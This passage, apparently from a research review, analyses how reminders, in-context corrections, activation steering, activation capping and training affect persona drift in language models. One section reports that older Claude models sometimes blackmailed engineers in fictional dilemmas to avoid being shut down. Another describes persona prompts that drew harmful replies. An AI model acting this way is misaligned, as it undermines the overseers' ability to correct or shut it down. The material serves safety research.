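When the reminder was the full role description, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points from one block to the next if the next block had a reminder, and fell by 5.2 points if it didn't. With a two-sentence reminder, the score fell by about 0.6 points if the next block had a reminder and 4.8 points if it didn't.

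Some of this contrast comes from timing, because the persona faded fastest at the start, before any reminders. The conversations without reminders lost about 8 points between the first two blocks and, according to the fitted slope, 2.4 points in each later block. If the conversations with reminders also lost 8 points at the start, they still lost between 3 and 4 points in each later block without a reminder. That is faster than the 2.4 points, as we would expect if the score falls back after a reminder.

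The comparison with untreated conversations also suggests that most of the benefit was gone within a few turns. Scores with the full description on the fixed schedule were significantly higher only in the third, fifth and seventh blocks. The researchers corrected strictly for 35 comparisons, so a smaller effect may have remained in the fourth and sixth.

Leins and colleagues also tried sending a reminder only when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. This typically took four or five reminders instead of three, without a clear overall advantage. The decline was slower by 0.11 points per block, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.29. The table shows that the reminder's content, which includes the instructions about specific behaviours that had faded, mattered more.

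| Reminder | Mean, first block | Mean, last block | SD, first block | SD, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 7.7 | 10.4 |
| Specific instructions | 26.6 | 18.9 | 7.5 | 8.9 |

Repeating the full description kept the final mean 5.6 points above that of the untreated conversations, but it also produced the widest spread. The figures pool four models and two levels of symptoms, so the description may have worked well in some models and hardly at all in others. The average gain is a poor guide to what happened in a single conversation. The last block on the fixed schedule also includes a reply with a reminder in view, so the final means don't measure what remained after removal.

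### One correction that stays in the conversation

Ding and colleagues tested a correction of about 78 tokens that they inserted once, after a long coding session, and left in place. One user message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and no opinions about the user. Another asks for commands on a single line and gives an example. The model's replies are scripted acknowledgements.

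The table gives the average scores of four Claude models on the five coding questions, where 3 is fully assistant-like.

| Model | After filler | After the coding session | After the session and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 |

Ding and colleagues describe the correction as restoring the original persona, but all four models scored higher after it than after filler. Opus 4.1, which had no drift to correct, gained 1.84 points. The correction may have brought the models closer to how they behave in a new chat, where replies can be more cautious than after filler. It may also have made them more cautious than they would be either in a new chat or after filler. Ding and colleagues accept that it works as a general reset rather than a remedy for drift.

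The correction was also compared with three placebos that had the same layout but neutral content, such as converting kilometres to metres. Across ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.54 with no insertion, 1.90 to 2.16 with the placebos and 2.91 with the correction. A short, orderly exchange with neutral content therefore produced between a quarter and nearly half of the gain. The reported margin of 0.91 points is the correction's lead over the unit conversions. Its lead over the highest-scoring placebo, which asked for numbered lists, is 0.75.

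The rest of the gain depends on the content of the correction. For example, telling a model that it has no aesthetic preferences almost dictates its answer to a question about the most beautiful code. Stating the instruction before the session and again before the question worked slightly better, at 2.99.

These averages limit how many replies can be in the tail. On a scale from 0 to 3, a mean of 2.91 allows at most 3 per cent of replies to score 0, while a mean near the middle, such as 1.54, would allow almost half.

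The correction's effects outside the coding questions were narrower. With only the reminder about being an AI, the answers about preferences became fully assistant-like, but only about 30 per cent of commands had the requested format. With only the formatting example, about 95 per cent of commands had that format, and the answers about preferences did not change. Each half of the correction changed the behaviour it addressed, much as prompt B changed only the conversations about bereavement.

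In another test, Sonnet 5 had to follow four strict formats that the correction never mentioned, such as a plain-text table with exact columns. It succeeded in 82.1 per cent of cases without an insertion, 90.2 per cent with the correction and 89.4 per cent with a placebo. The correction's statements about the model's persona therefore had no detectable effect beyond the placebo's on these formats.

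The correction's effect on answers about preferences lasted well. Sonnet 4.5 still gave the most assistant-like answer to all five questions after 20 further exchanges, and Sonnet 5 stayed near the top of the scale about 100 messages later. The gain in formatting shrank over the same distance, from 12.9 percentage points to 3.3. However, the correction stayed in the context throughout, so these results show only that the model kept following it. To test whether the effect would survive removal, Ding and colleagues could delete the correction and keep the replies that the model wrote after it. The 20 exchanges with Sonnet 4.5 are unsuitable for this test because the researchers scripted both sides.

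### Adding a vector to the activations

To steer through activations, a developer adds a persona vector while the model computes its reply:

a′ = a + α × v

Steering replaces an activation a with a + αv, where v is the persona vector and α is the strength. If v is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and α is 3, an activation at (2, 1) moves to (3.8, 3.4), and its projection onto v rises from 2.0 to 5.0. Every activation moves by the same amount, so at the steered layer the mean projection rises and the spread stays the same. The replies may not follow this pattern, because later layers process the changed activations in ways that depend on the rest of the text.

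Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. On average, expression of the intended behaviour rose at low strengths, peaked and then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell across the whole range. A likely reason for the decline in the behaviour is that a model steered too strongly no longer writes sensible text, so a judge finds little sign of the behaviour in it.

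The best method depended on the behaviour. For personality traits, steering averaged 90.8 out of 100 and a prompt averaged 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51.4 and the prompt scored 89.1. Adding a vector can evidently make a model sound more outgoing, but it is a poor way to supply biographical facts.

Steering also produced much less relevant and coherent replies than prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 versus about 80, and coherence averaged 49.3 versus about 88. Since Bas and Novak report means, we can't tell whether most replies were mediocre or whether about half were fine and the rest useless. A developer could tolerate mediocre replies more easily than an assistant that fails half the time.

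The effect of a steering vector depends on the rest of the context. Frising and Balcells asked Llama 3.3 70B to choose the five statements that suited it from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. As they increased the steering strength, the choices moved in steps from introverted to extraverted. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, the choices stayed extraverted at every strength, including those that should have made the model introverted.

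Most deployed assistants have a system prompt, and many of these prompts describe a character, so a test without one could greatly overstate the effect of steering in the product. However, the cancellation result covers only one trait and one model, and the researchers added the vector only at the last token of the prompt. They couldn't steer more strongly because the text became gibberish at strengths above 0.4. They saw little effect of steering in open-ended answers, but they judged this by reading the replies instead of scoring them.

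Part of the weakness may come from adding the same amount everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes activations. When a prompt asked a model to be sycophantic, it shifted the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The researchers therefore trained a method that sets the strength for each token:

a′ = a + α × λ(a) × v

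λ(a) = max(0, a · w + b)

Training adjusts v, w and b so that the steered activations resemble those that a successful prompt produces. Where λ(a) is 0, steering leaves the activation unchanged.

The researchers tested three personas: evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up. They adjusted the steering strength, α, to keep average coherence at 80 out of 100, then compared how strongly the replies showed each persona. For Llama 3.2 3B, steering one layer with the usual difference-in-means vector gave a score of 46.1, and the new method gave 91.1. Most of the improvement came from learning a better vector, which alone raised the score to 79.3. Setting the strength for each token added the remaining 11.8 points.

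Steering all layers worked about as well as a prompt or better. At the same coherence as the prompt, the new method, which varies the steering strength, scored 92.5 to the prompt's 91.5 in Llama 3.2 3B, and 83.9 to 71.6 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering all layers at a constant strength did almost as well as the new method or slightly better in these two models, so varying the strength helps mainly when steering a single layer.

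A method that closely imitates a prompt may well share the prompt's limits. Heyman and Vandeputte tested personas with new questions, but only in single replies and without a competing character description. They found that a vector and a prompt can reinforce each other when both target the same behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, adding a vector to a formatting instruction raised the share of correct replies from 67 to 83 per cent. This stronger method has yet to be tested with a vector and a prompt that specify different personas, the combination used in Frising and Balcells's experiment.

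### Limiting the tail

A constant vector moves every reply, including those that needed no change. The researchers who found the Assistant Axis proposed activation capping as an alternative. It changes an activation only when its projection on the axis falls below a chosen limit τ:

a′ = a − min(a · v − τ, 0) × v

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. Despite its name, capping as used here prevents the projection onto v from falling below τ. Suppose τ is 3. An activation with a projection of 5 stays the same, because the minimum in the formula is 0. If the projection is 1, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 3.

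Limiting the tail also changes the mean and the spread. Suppose four activations have projections of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the limit raises the 1 to 3. The mean rises from 4.0 to 4.5, and the standard deviation falls from 2.2 to 1.7. A tester who saw only the rise in the mean might conclude that all four activations had moved, when only one had.

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 pairs, each combining a harmful question with a system prompt that assigned a persona likely to answer it. Without capping, 65 to 89 per cent of the replies were harmful, depending on the model. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping a block of middle to late layers reduced the rate by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

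This is a direct count of replies in the tail, so it is more informative than an average projection. But cutting those starting rates by 60 per cent would still leave more than a quarter of the replies harmful, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when no prompt assigned a persona. The researchers also used these tests to choose the best combination of layers and limit, so the benefit would probably be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

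Capping affects more than rare lapses. The researchers set the limit close to the default assistant's average projection, so if the projections are roughly symmetrical around that average, about half of the default assistant's activations fall below the limit. The steady test scores suggest that raising them to the limit does little harm to the abilities tested. The scores don't show whether the assistant is still as warm or playful, or can still play a pirate when a user asks.

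Developers who use capping should still count bad replies, because in Ding and colleagues' measurements, steering restored the projection but not the cautious manner.

### How far the effects of training carry

Training changes the weights, so its effects don't depend on a prompt or vector staying in place, but they can still be narrow. The 2025 paper that introduced persona vectors found that when fine-tuning changed a model's character, its activations shifted along the matching vectors, and larger shifts went with stronger expression of the trait. These shifts are changes in an average, which can hide large differences in the tail, as happened in Nghiem and colleagues' two Llama runs.

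*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of training carry over to other situations. Older Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on one test of such dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

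Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought this training worked, but it had mostly changed behaviour in the contexts it covered. The advice training is more encouraging, because advising someone else about a dilemma is quite different from facing one with tools and a goal. Even so, a rate near zero on one test is weak evidence about rare misbehaviour in contexts the test doesn't include.

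Later training can also weaken the effect of earlier training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about misaligned AI before its reasoning training. The documents made the model less aligned in situations similar to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. Training on documents about aligned rather than misaligned AI made little difference in more realistic chats and agent tasks.

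Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had more success training models on documents that discuss a model's specification, the developer's description of how it should behave, before fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the documents discussed different specifications. This approach may have worked better because the fine-tuning gave the models examples to interpret in light of the documents, whereas reasoning training may have had little to do with the documents. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this explanation needs a direct comparison.

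### Which unit has changed

Evidence about the whole distribution is still limited. Leins and colleagues published standard deviations and scores from blocks after a reminder was gone. Kutasov and colleagues counted bad replies, as did the capping experiments, which describes one tail of the distribution. Ding and colleagues relied mainly on average scores with the correction still in the context. Bas and Novak reported average scores with steering switched on, as did Heyman and Vandeputte. Frising and Balcells reported which statements the model chose under steering. None of the prompt and activation experiments compared the spread before, during and after an intervention in both familiar and new contexts.

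Whether a change counts as lasting also depends on whether we are studying the weights alone or the complete system that users interact with, which includes a fixed system prompt, tools and settings. Prompts and activation steering never change the weights, however strongly they affect the replies. But a company that adds "be warm" to every system prompt, or caps activations on all its servers, has changed the system, and that can shift the mean in every context for as long as the company keeps the change in place.

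A correction that a user types into one conversation changes only the context of that conversation, but it becomes part of the unit if the developer's software adds it to every conversation. Ding and colleagues found that putting the reminder about being an AI in the system prompt gave averages of 2.50 to 2.85 in the four Claude models, slightly below the scores for the correction within the conversation but well above the scores without either. A permanent instruction can therefore shift how a deployed assistant answers at least these questions.

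Training produces new weights and so a new unit, even if the product keeps its name. The change therefore lasts longer than the effect of a prompt, but it isn't necessarily broader. A newly trained model could be a point warmer with bereaved users and unchanged with everyone else, while a system prompt on the old weights could make every conversation a little warmer.
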